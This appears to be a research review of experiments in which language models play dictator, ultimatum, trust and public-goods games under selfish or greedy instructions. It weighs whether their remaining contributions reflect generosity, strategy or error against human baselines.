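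People were far less consistent. In five of the six games, 27 to 78 percent of Charness and Rabin's participants chose Left. Horton and colleagues also searched for the mix of selfish, fair and efficiency-minded agents that best reproduced the human choices, and the selfish share was 51 to 56 percent for every model. A model told to be selfish in these games is therefore much more selfish than people are on average, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Llama stayed close to the human mean.

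The two experiments used different instructions, different sets of choices and different models. Any of these could explain the gap.

### Selfish traits and characters

Giving 22 percent is a lot for someone selfish, though Llama could have given a little without leaving its role. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) sorted human participants by how much they gave in a dictator game with 50 units. They classed people who gave less than 5 units as selfish, about 30 percent of the group, and people who gave 15 or more as unselfish. A gift of 22 percent would be 11 units, which is above the selfish range but below the unselfish one.

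Other models have also given much less when told to play a selfish character. Phelps and Russell's older experiments let three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 give between $0 and $4. Most gifts were either nothing or $2, half the maximum.

| Characters | Average gift |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% |
| Cooperative | 38% |
| Control | 18% |
| Selfish | 5% |
| Competitive | 3% |

The selfish characters still gave 5 points, or 18 percent of the human baseline. The experiment doesn't show what share of default giving they removed, because the control prompts also contained a selfish instruction. Giving was 72 percent lower with the selfish characters than with those control prompts. One selfish character, the strategist, was told to put its own success "above all else", which is close to the exclusive self-interest in Horton and colleagues' prompt.

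Phelps and Russell conclude that selfish and competitive characters consistently offered nothing, which is roughly right. But the selfish group gave 5 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points. If no gift had exceeded half, the standard deviation could have been at most about 15 points, so some selfish characters must have given away more than half. Generosity is unlikely to be the reason. The labels and order of the options varied between prompts, so the model may sometimes have picked the wrong option.

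Ou and colleagues tested the trait in a trust game, where the receiver's decision closely resembles a dictator's. A sender and a receiver start with 12 points each. The sender passes on 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, the experimenter triples them, and the receiver then returns any amount they like. A single-round game ends there, so a self-interested receiver returns nothing. Unlike a dictator, though, the receiver may want to repay a favor.

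The experiment used the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (which Google later renamed Gemini) from late 2023 and early 2024. Returns are shares of everything the receiver holds. The default figures come from each model's reported distance from the human average.

| Chatbot | Returned by default | Returned as a selfish player | Sent as a selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 23% | 0% | 20% |
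| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 7% | 23% |
| Bard | 27% | 17% | 49% |

When told to be selfish, Claude returned nothing as a receiver, and ChatGPT-4 returned less than a quarter of what it did by default. Bard returned as much as people given no instruction, who averaged 17 percent. The people whom Ou and colleagues had classed as selfish returned 18 percent, more than Claude or ChatGPT-4 did.

The amounts sent are harder to interpret, because sending points can be an investment. A sender who passes on 4 points leaves the receiver with 24 and profits if the receiver returns more than a sixth of them. A sender who passes on all 12 leaves the receiver with 48 and profits if the receiver returns more than a quarter. Both thresholds assume that a receiver who gets nothing returns nothing. A selfish sender who expected the human average return of 17 percent would roughly break even on 4 points. Claude's and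 ChatGPT-4's sending may therefore reflect expected returns rather than generosity. Bard's 49 percent would require higher expected returns, and Bard itself returned too little as a selfish receiver to justify that expectation.

The number of games makes these results look more reliable than they are. Ou and colleagues collected 600 to 700 single-round games for each chatbot and persona, but they asked the chatbot to play both sides of 30 games in each request. Games in the same reply were not independent, and the chatbot may have varied its moves to make the list look realistic.

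Even so, Claude's results show that a model can interpret "selfish" as an instruction to keep everything. Llama may have shared because the word is vague, but that doesn't explain why Claude, given the same word, did not.

### Two options or a free amount

Two-option games can hide a small amount of generosity. A model willing to give up $10 but not $50 gives $10 if it can choose any amount, but nothing if it must either keep everything or split the money equally, even though its preferences are the same in both games.

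The selfish option can also be the more equal one. In the game where Left pays the dictator 600 and the recipient 400, and Right pays them 300 and 700, Left gives the dictator more and has the smaller gap between the two players. A model that chose based on both its own payoff and fairness would pick Left every time. A selfish choice is better evidence of obedience in games where the selfish option is less equal.

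Llama could reach 22 percent by giving about $22 every time, or by giving half in 44 percent of runs and nothing in the rest. A choice between giving nothing and giving half might have hidden its generosity in the first case, but would have shown it clearly in the second.

Llama-3-70B can look selfish in one version of the dictator game and very generous in another. Horton and colleagues found that it leaned toward the selfish option by default, whereas Einwiller and colleagues found that it often gave away most of the money when it could choose any amount. These results suggest that the format matters, though the prompts differed in other ways too. Neither result involves a selfish instruction, so they don't measure obedience.

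GPT-3.5's results suggest that format isn't the whole explanation. Phelps and Russell offered it five amounts, including $1, and their selfish characters still kept about 95 percent of the money. A direct test would have Llama-3.1-8B play each version of the game under each of the two instructions, "You are a selfish decision maker" and "You only care about your own payoff".

### Model size and age

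Zhang and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while Horton and colleagues used one with 70 billion. A smaller model may be worse at turning a description of a character into a choice. Some evidence suggests that newer models do this better. According to Phelps and Russell, Horton's earlier experiments gave the same sentence about caring only for one's own payoff to several versions of GPT-3, and it changed the choices of only the newer versions.

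The single word "selfish" still cut Llama-3.1-8B's giving by more than half, though not to zero. The model also had to answer immediately, without working out what a selfish player would do. Phelps and Russell asked for an explanation in some prompts and forbade one in others, so a ban on reasoning doesn't always leave a large gift.

Model size also affects default giving, which complicates comparisons between models. Cook and colleagues suggest that size helps explain why Llama 4 Scout offers nearly half by default while the larger Maverick offers about a fifth. If both offered nothing after a selfish instruction, Scout would have changed its behavior more, even though both had followed the instruction equally well.

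The most plausible explanation for Llama giving 22 percent is that the instruction was loose and the model was small and had to answer immediately. This is still a guess, because Zhang and colleagues tested only one model with one kind of instruction. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so 22 percent is a poor estimate of what the strongest models of late 2026 would give.

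## Ultimatum game: offers and rejections by models told to be greedy or selfish

An ultimatum proposer may make a high offer only to avoid rejection. To judge whether a model told to be greedy is still generous, we need to know what a purely selfish proposer would offer in the same position.

### The best selfish offer

Suppose a proposer offers a share s of the money and believes that the responder will accept with probability p(s). The proposer keeps 1 − s if the responder accepts and gets nothing otherwise, so a selfish proposer chooses the s that maximizes

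(1 − s) × p(s)

The table works this out for $100, with invented acceptance rates.

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if accepted | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 15% | $90 | $13.50 |
| $20 | 35% | $80 | $28.00 |
| $30 | 65% | $70 | $45.50 |
| $40 | 90% | $60 | $54.00 |
| $50 | 100% | $50 | $50.00 |
| $60 | 100% | $40 | $40.00 |

The best offer for a selfish proposer is $40. Raising an offer increases the proposer's expected earnings as long as the chance of acceptance grows by a larger factor than the proposer's share shrinks. Going from $30 to $40 multiplies the chance of acceptance by 1.38 and the proposer's share by 0.86, which raises expected earnings. Expected earnings fall between $40 and $50, where the factors are 1.11 and 0.83.

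For a proposer with these beliefs, a $50 offer is $10 more generous than the most profitable offer, $40, and has an expected cost of $4. Offering $10 instead of $40 lowers the proposer's expected earnings but doesn't show more selfishness. If the proposer instead believes that the responder will accept any positive amount, the most profitable offer is $1, so $39 of a $40 offer is generosity.

Offers above half are easier to judge. Offering $60 of $100 earns the proposer more on average than offering $50 only if responders accept the equal split less than 80 percent as often as they accept $60. People hardly ever refuse an equal split, so a proposer who offers more than half is almost always being generous or has misjudged the responder.

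When a model offers less than half, we need some evidence of how it expects the responder to react. A researcher can ask it how likely the responder is to accept each offer, or have it play the responder and see which offers it accepts. A researcher can also have the same model play the dictator game, where the recipient can't reject the split, and compare how much it gives in the two games.

### What models offer by default

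Araujo and Uhlig had six models play both roles without any selfish instruction, with sums from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI. As responders, the models named the lowest share they would accept. The table gives averages over all these situations.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Difference |
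|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 11 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 17 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 34 points |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 16 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 32 points |

If each model predicted that the responder would accept the same offers it would, the last column would be the generous part of its offer. Llama 3.3 70B offers less than Mistral but is more generous by this measure, because it would accept far less itself. However, a model may predict that people would reject some offers it would accept.

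The models' explanations for their offers mostly concern rejection. Mistral's advice, for example, was to keep $1 and offer $9 to another AI to make a non-zero payoff more likely. This earns more on average than an equal split only if the responder accepts a $5 offer less than a fifth as often as a $9 offer. As a responder, Mistral set a minimum that averaged just under half the money, which doesn't fit its advice. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model arrived at its offer. Still, a generous offer may come from overestimating the risk of rejection, which a selfish instruction wouldn't necessarily correct.

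They also estimated what share of their maximum possible earnings the proposers gave up. They assumed that human responders accept offers of 25 percent or more and refuse anything less, and that AI responders use the model's own average minimum. Playing for itself against another AI, Llama 3.3 70B gave up 96 percent of its possible earnings and GPT-5 mini gave up 8 percent. Against a person, GPT-5 mini gave up 60 percent.

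Many of GPT-5 mini's offers to people were below 25 percent, and the calculation counts each of these as earning nothing, so its forgone payoff does not mean that it suddenly became generous to them. Forgone payoff includes losses from offering too much and from offering too little, and it depends heavily on the assumed cutoff. Among the American students described in the first section, offering 20 percent of $100 would earn $52 on average, which is 13 percent less than the $60 from the best offer. Under the 25 percent cutoff, the same offer would earn nothing.

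Higher stakes made four of the six models less generous. Each tenfold increase in the sum lowered Llama 3.2's average offer by 13 points and those of DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama 3.3 by 5 to 9 points. Gemma's offers rose by about 6 points, and GPT-5 mini's didn't change.

### A prompt that explains the selfish choice

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, copied an experiment that Steffen Andersen and colleagues had run in villages in northeast India. The original instructions explain to the proposer that a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer, and that a proposer facing such a responder earns most by offering the minimum.

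The prompt comes close to a selfish instruction, but it describes what a money-maximizer would do without telling the model to be one. It also asks the model to respond as if it were human. The offers therefore show what the model gives by default, after a strong hint about how to earn the most.

The villagers read the same hint as the models, which makes the human comparison unusually good. They offered 19 percent on average, less than half the usual offer of about 40 percent. Polachek and colleagues ran ten models 150 times in each condition, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees and with or without 493 rupees of starting wealth.

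| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more than it gives as a dictator? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest sum |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| Villagers | 19% | Not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
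| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

GPT-5.1 offered more than twice as much as people who had read the same text. Newer models were not consistently closer to the self-interest prediction. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2 percent, while its successor offered 38 percent.

The last column helps separate strategy from generosity. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as a dictator. As a proposer, it most often offered a single rupee but sometimes much more. Its written reasoning was about how little it could offer without risking a rejection, so the larger offers look strategic. Half of the models gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers, so the risk of rejection can't explain their offers. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to distinguish between the two games.

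Most models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter to a money-maximizer. Nine of the ten offered less when the prompt gave them starting wealth, though for some the difference was tiny. Seven models offered more when the prompt ended by repeating the request to respond as a human, even though most of them already offered more than the villagers. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fell steadily as the sum grew.

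### Greedy proposers

Sreedhar and Chilton ran an early experiment with greedy personas, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The players divided a new dollar in each of five rounds. In one version, a single model wrote strategies for both players and then simulated the whole game. In the other, two separate agents played each other, and neither could see the other's personality. Each version had 40 games per model, split evenly among the four pairings of greedy and fair players.

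Every proposer's strategy matched its assigned personality, in both versions and with both models. But the test was lenient, because a greedy proposer passed if it offered anything less than half. An opening offer of 49 cents would count as greedy, so this result doesn't measure how much generosity remained.

One greedy strategy began with an offer of 10 cents and added 5 cents after each rejection. It also included a cutoff beyond which the proposer "would rather end up with nothing than give away more." A selfish player has no such cutoff, since keeping even a few cents is better than nothing. The model seems to have interpreted "greedy" as including a dislike of giving as well as a wish to earn.

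Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*. They described the persona more precisely: "A greedy person is someone who is selfish and only cares about themselves." Proposers and responders could each be greedy, fair or selfless, and they had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide $10. If the responder refused an offer, the proposer made another offer to divide the same $10. Both got nothing if they hadn't agreed by the end of the last round.

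Six models played 2,700 games in all. They either answered directly or first reasoned in one of four ways: step by step, about their own beliefs and wishes, about the other player's, or about both. With each move, they also chose a strategy from a list. Proposers told to be greedy picked a greedy strategy for their opening offer in 896 of 899 games.

Every proposer's prompt, including those for the fair and selfless personas, included the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your share of the money." The fair proposers were also instructed to be fair, so their offers can't serve as a default to compare with the greedy ones. They still opened with a fair strategy in 848 of 900 games, but this is weak evidence that they resisted a selfish instruction, because the prompt also told them to prioritize consistency with their persona.

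The greedy proposers ended up with 60 to 64 percent of the money on average. Yadav and colleagues had expected them to keep at least 70 percent, based loosely on human experiments. They suggest that training models to be cooperative keeps them from fully acting out extreme characters. That may be true of the older models, whose greedy opening offers missed the 70 percent target by an average of 62 cents more than their fair ones missed an equal split.

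The final division is a poor measure of generosity, though, because it also depends on the responder. This is clearest in a follow-up with newer models. The table shows the share of the money that greedy proposers kept in games that ended in a deal, when the models answered without extra reasoning. Each figure comes from at most ten games.

| Greedy proposer | Against a fair responder | Against a greedy responder | Against a selfless responder |
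|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 74% | 83% | 67% |

Yadav and colleagues scored the opening offers separately, and in these Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 nano all met the greedy target, claiming at least 70 percent. Opus proposed equal splits later, after responders had rejected its opening offers. Yadav and colleagues describe those equal splits as falling short of the persona.

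The scores partly show how the Opus games went. Against fair and greedy responders, every game lasted all five rounds and ended with an equal split. The four refused offers averaged $2.50, so Opus may have offered $1, $2, $3 and $4 before the final $5. Selfless responders accepted at once, and Opus offered them only about $1.

A generous proposer would have had no reason to start so low. Opus behaved like a greedy proposer that raised its offer when refused, and a final offer of $5 can be the best selfish reply to someone who has just refused $4. So these games show no clear residual generosity in Opus, even though it gave away half the money.

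GPT-5.2 also opened greedily, but it ended up keeping 47 to 48 percent against greedy responders. Whether its last concession was generous depends on whether it expected the responder to refuse an equal split.

Extra reasoning sometimes reduced the proposer's share. When both players first reasoned about their own and each other's wishes, Gemini's greedy proposer kept 55 percent against a selfless responder, down from 85, and the games lasted 3.7 rounds on average, up from 1.4. In the main experiment, once Yadav and colleagues allowed for the similarity of repeated games, the effects of the proposer's persona remained statistically significant, but most differences between the ways of reasoning did not.

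They also withdrew a conclusion from the original version of the paper, that greedy proposers matched human norms better when they departed from greedy strategies. In October 2026, they traced this result to a coding error that had included combinations of persona and strategy that never occurred.

### When a rejection costs money

A payoff maximizer never refuses a positive offer if no further round can follow, whatever it believes about the proposer.

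An inequity-averse responder might, and the cutoff given in the first section follows from Fehr and Schmidt's formula. A responder who accepts a share s below one half gets s but is behind by 1 − 2s. If a is the weight on being behind (α in the earlier sections), the utility of accepting is

s − a(1 − 2s)

Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, which has a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts if s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0. Collecting the terms in s gives s(1 + 2a) ≥ a, or

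s ≥ a/(1 + 2a)

A selfish responder has a = 0, which gives a rejection threshold of zero. The human estimate from the dictator section, a = 0.42, gives a threshold of about 23 percent.

Solving the same equation for a gives a = s/(1 − 2s), which can be used to estimate a from a responder's threshold. A responder whose lowest acceptable share is 10 percent has an a of 0.125. At 40 percent a is 2, at 45 percent it is 4.5, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches half. The average thresholds in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment give an a of 0.002 for GPT-5 mini and about 7 for Mistral. By default, then, GPT-5 mini behaves almost exactly like a selfish responder, while Mistral would give up nearly half the money to avoid getting slightly less than the proposer.

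Aversion to being behind can't explain why a responder would refuse an equal split, because neither player is behind. The formula also rules out refusing more than half, because it assumes that people never dislike being ahead enough to give up their own money. A model that rejects half must have some other reason, such as holding out for a better offer or playing a character who demands to win.

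Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, used the same equation to estimate *a* for older models. They first checked whether each model could work out what both players would receive, and six of nine passed. The models then played with sums of $2 to $10, and Ross and colleagues defined each model's threshold as the smallest offer it accepted more than half the time. Most of the models accepted lower offers than people do, so the estimates of *a* for them were below the human ones. Llama 2 13B was the exception and rejected every offer.

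These estimates are coarse because offers were in whole dollars. A perfectly selfish responder that accepted $1 out of $10 and refused only $0 would get an estimated a of 0.125, although its true value is zero.

Ross and colleagues' estimates of how much the models minded being ahead are less useful. They calculated this weight as one minus the average share offered. Taken literally, this formula would give the highest possible score to a proposer who offered nothing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which offered 62 percent, would get 0.38, and GPT-4, which offered 46 percent, would get 0.54. An ultimatum offer also reflects the risk of rejection, so it would be a poor basis for this estimate even with a different formula.

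Ross and colleagues also varied the system prompt, but only in how it asked the model to lay out its answer. This significantly changed offers from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. None of these prompts told the model to be selfish, so all the results describe default behavior.

In a separate gambling experiment, directly instructing GPT-4 to adopt or drop an aversion to risk or losses didn't reliably change its choices. Giving it a single worked example was more effective. A model may therefore remain averse to inequality even when explicitly instructed not to be.

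### Does "greedy" mean a tough bargainer?

For a responder, greed can mean accepting any amount of money or holding out for more. Sreedhar and Chilton adopted the second meaning, counting a greedy responder's decisions as consistent with its personality only if it rejected every offer of half or less. In a one-shot game, a responder who followed this rule would turn down 50 cents and receive nothing.

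One strategy classified as inconsistent with greed would have earned more. The responder refused offers below 40 cents at first, gradually lowered its demands and planned to take any positive amount in the last round, although it also mentioned a minimum of 15 cents. That is close to what a payoff maximizer would do. Only 60 percent of responder strategies matched their personalities when a single GPT-4 model planned for both players, but some of the mismatches may have been good selfish play.

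In a repeated ultimatum game, a selfish responder can gain by rejecting a low offer if that raises later offers. Each round in Sreedhar and Chilton's version has its own dollar, so refusing 10 cents in the first round costs the responder 10 cents. The responder earns more overall if the refusal raises the four remaining offers by more than 2.5 cents each on average. A refusal in the last round can't raise later offers, so a selfish responder accepts any offer then.

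In Yadav and colleagues' version, a refusal costs even less because the same $10 can still be split in the next round. If another round follows, the responder loses only the chance to accept the current offer, and gains if the next one is higher. Refusing four times against Claude Opus 4.8 raised the offer from about $1 to $5. Those rejections earned money, so they aren't evidence that the responder cared about fairness.

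Waiting helped the responder only because the proposer gave in. Backward induction implies that if both players were perfectly selfish and knew when the game would end, the responder would gain nothing by waiting, because the proposer could offer the minimum in round five and the responder would accept it.

The greedy responders' final-round behavior is more informative than their early refusals. Yadav and colleagues expected them to hold out for at least 60 percent. When Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played greedy responders against greedy proposers without extra reasoning, they settled for half in the fifth round in every game. This is scored as $1 short of greedy behavior, although $5 of the $10 was better than nothing. In the same pairing, GPT-5.4 nano accepted an average of only $1.75 in the eight out of ten games that ended in a deal.

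These results suggest that telling the models to be greedy made them bargain but not insist on winning. But the persona may have mattered less than it seems, because Opus also refused low offers and accepted half when it played a fair responder. Nobody offered the greedy version $1 in the fifth round, so we don't know whether it would have accepted.

In the main experiment, 93.7 percent of the 300 games between two greedy players ended in a deal. In the other 19, the responder refused the last offer and ended up with nothing, giving up money if that offer was above zero.

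This still isn't clear evidence of a taste for fairness. The system prompts mention a maximum number of rounds without giving the number, so a responder may have been waiting for a sixth round that never came. It may also have been overplaying its character. With a fair persona, Opus repeatedly refused offers of the entire $10 from a selfless proposer before finally accepting. It can hardly have been trying to make money, and was most likely following the description "willing to share equally".

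Personas with broader negative traits would make rejections even harder to interpret. Araujo and Uhlig mention work by Vinícius Ferraz and colleagues on the "dark factor" of personality, a general tendency to put one's own interests first even when this harms others. Like the competitive characters discussed earlier, a character who enjoys other people's losses might refuse a low offer for reasons unrelated to fairness.

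A cleaner test would drop the persona and tell the responder to maximize its own earnings in a single, final round. The responder could be given every offer from $0 to $100, both with and without this instruction. A payoff maximizer would accept any offer of $1 or more. If the model still refused $10 under the instruction, the cause would have to be a preference that the instruction did not override or a reasoning error, since refusing could not lead to a better offer later.

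### Offers made for someone else

Companies and individuals who use a model to negotiate will usually want it to protect their money, so its behavior when playing for itself may not be the best guide to how it will act for them. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B offered an estimated 92 percent of $10 when it played for itself and 20 percent when it advised a person. DeepSeek's offers fell by 13 percentage points, GPT-5 mini's by 10 and Llama 3.2's by 5, while Gemma's and Mistral's barely changed.

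The advice prompts asked how much the person should propose and why. They didn't tell the model to maximize the person's earnings, so this is also default behavior. The change may be because a model has no use for money, whereas the person asking for advice does. The wording may also contribute. When Llama played for itself, the prompt said that it had $10 "to distribute", and the answer form had separate fields for the amount to keep and the amount to "distribute", so Llama may have read the prompt as a request to hand the money out.

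Generous offers in a game where the model plays for itself don't show that it would give away a user's money. A model can also lose a user money by recommending offers that are too low. Under the 25 percent cutoff, Llama's advice for playing against another person lost 83 percent of the possible earnings. Since the advice was usually far less generous, much of this loss came from offers that the responder was assumed to refuse.

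How people react to an offer may also depend on who makes it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) surveyed 2,658 people in representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how socially appropriate various choices were when a person made them and when a language model made them on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what most people think rather than their own opinion.

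In the British part, participants rated the appropriateness of all 11 ways to divide £10 in steps of £1. About half read that the dictator was a person, and the others read that the person had delegated the decision to a language model. Participants rated the model's divisions as less appropriate overall, although the most common rating didn't change. This was a dictator game, so the recipient couldn't refuse the division.

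In the survey's questions about rejecting ultimatum offers, people considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a machine than one from a person. They considered it no less appropriate for a machine to reject an offer than for a person to do so.

Niszczota and Antoniou cite experiments that found a similar pattern in decisions about money, rather than in ratings of appropriateness. In one, responders demanded more when a language model made the offer. In another, responders were more likely to refuse a disadvantageous offer from an AI system than from a person.

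If this holds, a model acting selfishly for its user should offer more than the user would. In the example at the start of this section, $40 was the best offer because responders accepted it 90 percent of the time. If they accepted $40 from a model only 80 percent of the time, that offer would earn $48 on average. An equal split would earn $50 if responders still always accepted it, so the model would offer half the money out of self-interest alone.

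## Public-goods game: contributions under an instruction to maximize one's own payoff

A contribution to a common pool, like an offer in the ultimatum game, can be generous or self-interested. In a single-round game, anything a model contributes after a selfish instruction reflects either remaining generosity or a mistake. But most public-goods experiments with language models last several rounds, which may give a selfish player a good reason to contribute early.

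### When contributing early pays

Suppose two players each receive 10 points a round for two rounds. The experimenter multiplies the points they contribute by 1.6 and splits the result equally, so each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player. One player contributes all 10 points in the first round and copies the other player's first-round contribution in the second. The table shows what the other player earns from four possible plans.

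| Contributes in round 1 | Contributes in round 2 | Earns in round 1 | Earns in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

The most profitable plan is to contribute everything at first and nothing afterwards. The first contribution loses the player 2 points, but it leads the partner to contribute 10 points in the second round, which earns the player 8. Over 20 rounds with the same partner, a selfish player would contribute everything for 19 rounds and nothing in the last, putting 95 percent of its points into the pool without being generous.

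Backward induction predicts zero only because it assumes that the partner is selfish too.

How much matching a selfish player needs depends on the size of the group. Suppose there are N players, and each contributed point returns r to everyone. Whenever the average contribution of the rest of the group rises by one point, each of the other players contributes b more in the next round. An extra point then costs the contributor 1 − r. It raises the others' combined contributions by b in the next round and by smaller amounts after that, because they also respond to one another. In a long game, contributing early pays if

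r × b / [1 − b(N − 2)/(N − 1)] > 1 − r

With two players, this simplifies to b > (1 − r)/r. The table solves it for the repeated games in this section.

| Players | Multiplier | Marginal per-capita return | Matching needed (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 93% |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 75% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 88% |

For people who cooperate conditionally, b is usually between 50 and 70 percent, according to research that Teo (2026) cites in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. A selfish player with partners like these should contribute early in the two-player game but not in the four-player game with the same multiplier. (It might still contribute in the larger group if it feared that one low contribution would make the others stop altogether.)

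The clearest tests are one-round games and the last round of repeated games. Nobody can respond to a contribution afterward, so a self-interested player would contribute nothing even if it expected others to be generous.

### Three prompts over 20 rounds

Long and Teplica compared three prompts in their repeated game. Every model was told the game would last 20 rounds. The neutral prompt contained only the rules, so it measures default giving. The selfish prompt also told the model to maximize its own payoff, while the collective prompt instead told it to "Prioritize collective welfare". A second study reworded both instructions, changing the collective one to "Prioritize mutual benefit".

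In both studies, GPT-4o played against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played against Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Each pair played 100 games with every combination of prompts. In a third study, four copies of one model played 50 games together, all with the same prompt. The multiplier was 1.6 in all three studies.

In the second study, GPT-4o's contributions fell over the course of the game when it had the selfish prompt, so it did not keep everything from the start. With the neutral or collective prompt, its contributions stayed level or rose, whatever prompt Sonnet 4 had.

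In the two-player game, a completely selfish player could also start above zero and then cut back, as GPT-4o did. It would only have to expect its partner to match a quarter of any increase in its contribution. GPT-4o's early contributions are therefore weak evidence that it remained generous under the instruction.

In the second study, Llama 4 always defected in the last round, even with the neutral and collective prompts, while Qwen3 did not. A final defection by Llama 4 therefore doesn't show that it was following the selfish instruction. In the first study, Qwen3 also defected in the last round.

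Long and Teplica also varied what they told the models about their partners. In half of the games, they described the partner as another AI agent. In the other half, they named the model's own type, so GPT-4o, for instance, was told that it was playing GPT-4o. This description was false in the two-player studies. The table shows how many more points per round a model contributed when told that it was playing its own type.

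| Model | Both selfish, first study | Both selfish, second study | Both neutral, first study | Both neutral, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.98 | +0.15 | +0.51 | +0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.25 | +0.53 | +0.47 | +0.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.96 | −0.47 | +0.19 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3 235B | +2.64 | −0.63 | +0.11 | −0.40 |

In the first study, selfish models paired with each other contributed 2 to 3 points more when they believed they were playing themselves. One possible reason is that a model expects a copy of itself to make the same choice. Long and Teplica noticed models occasionally mentioning that their opponent had similar reasoning abilities. If both players always contribute the same amount, each earns the most by contributing everything, so a selfish player who reasoned this way would contribute even in the last round. In standard game theory, this argument fails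 because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

The higher contributions may have a simpler explanation. According to the main text, the first study's selfish prompt for games against a named copy included the selfish instruction, but the version in the appendix omits it. If the models received the appendix version, they were not told to be selfish, and their higher contributions were what they give by default.

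The results partly fit this explanation. Naming the model's own type had little effect when both players had neutral prompts, or when both were selfish in the second study, where both versions of the prompt contained the instruction. But it did matter in some other cases, lowering contributions by 0.4 to 2.8 points when both players had the collective prompt in the first study.

The other changes in the second study may matter too. The first study repeated the rules and the partner's name every round. Sonnet 4 occasionally treated this repetition as a hint, and its output in one game included a complaint about a "SEVENTH reminder". The missing sentence is only one possible explanation, but it is serious enough that the first study's increases shouldn't count as resistance to a selfish instruction.

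The four-player study provides the best evidence that some generosity remains under selfish instructions. When instructed to maximize its own payoff, Qwen3 contributed more in all 20 rounds, by as much as 2.5 points, if it was also told it was playing with copies of itself. Its average contribution in the last round must therefore have been above zero. Even this could be selfish if Qwen3 expected its copies to choose as it did. Under the same selfish instruction, Llama 4 stopped contributing earlier when told it was playing with copies, and being told this made no significant difference to Sonnet 4's contributions.

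### Ten players who kept contributing

*How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, appears to show much more generosity. It put ten copies of a model in a group for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens per player and a multiplier of 2, so each contributed token returned 0.2 tokens to its contributor.

The prompt told each player to "maximize your total token count" by the end of the game, so whatever the models gave, they contributed under a selfish instruction. Huang and colleagues score a model by how little it contributes, so subtracting the score from 100 gives the average percentage contributed.

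| Model | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (three versions) | 57–82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 72% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 32% |
| Qwen2 72B | 19% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 16% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% |

Huang and colleagues interpret GPT-3.5's contributions as cooperation that puts the group ahead of the individual, but their further tests make it more likely that the model was making a mistake. GPT-3.5 contributed similar amounts even when contributions returned nothing to anyone. When one player never contributed, the nine others contributed more, whereas conditional cooperators would have contributed less.

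A second selfish instruction also barely changed GPT-3.5's contributions. When the prompt called it a selfish and greedy assistant, it contributed 63 percent, compared with 59 percent in the standard version. Five runs of the standard version ranged from 54 to 75 percent, so this difference could easily be chance. Asking the model to think step by step lowered its contributions to 44 percent.

Llama 3.1 8B contributed 80 percent in the public-goods game, although it was instructed to collect as many tokens as possible. The same model gave away 22 percent as a "selfish" dictator. A stable tendency to share would not obviously produce such a large gap. The public-goods game is harder to understand than the dictator game, so a high contribution can come from failing to work out that contributing lowers one's own payoff, rather than from generosity.

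Within the Llama and Mixtral families, the larger models contributed far less than the smaller ones. GPT-4o still contributed 9 percent and wrote that it would have no loss if it put nothing into the pot. With a jailbreak, a prompting technique meant to get around a model's safety training, GPT-4o contributed 11 percent.

These figures average all 20 rounds, so they may include early contributions that a model made to get the other players to match them. With ten players, the others would need to match 88 percent of any increase to keep it from lowering the model's own payoff.

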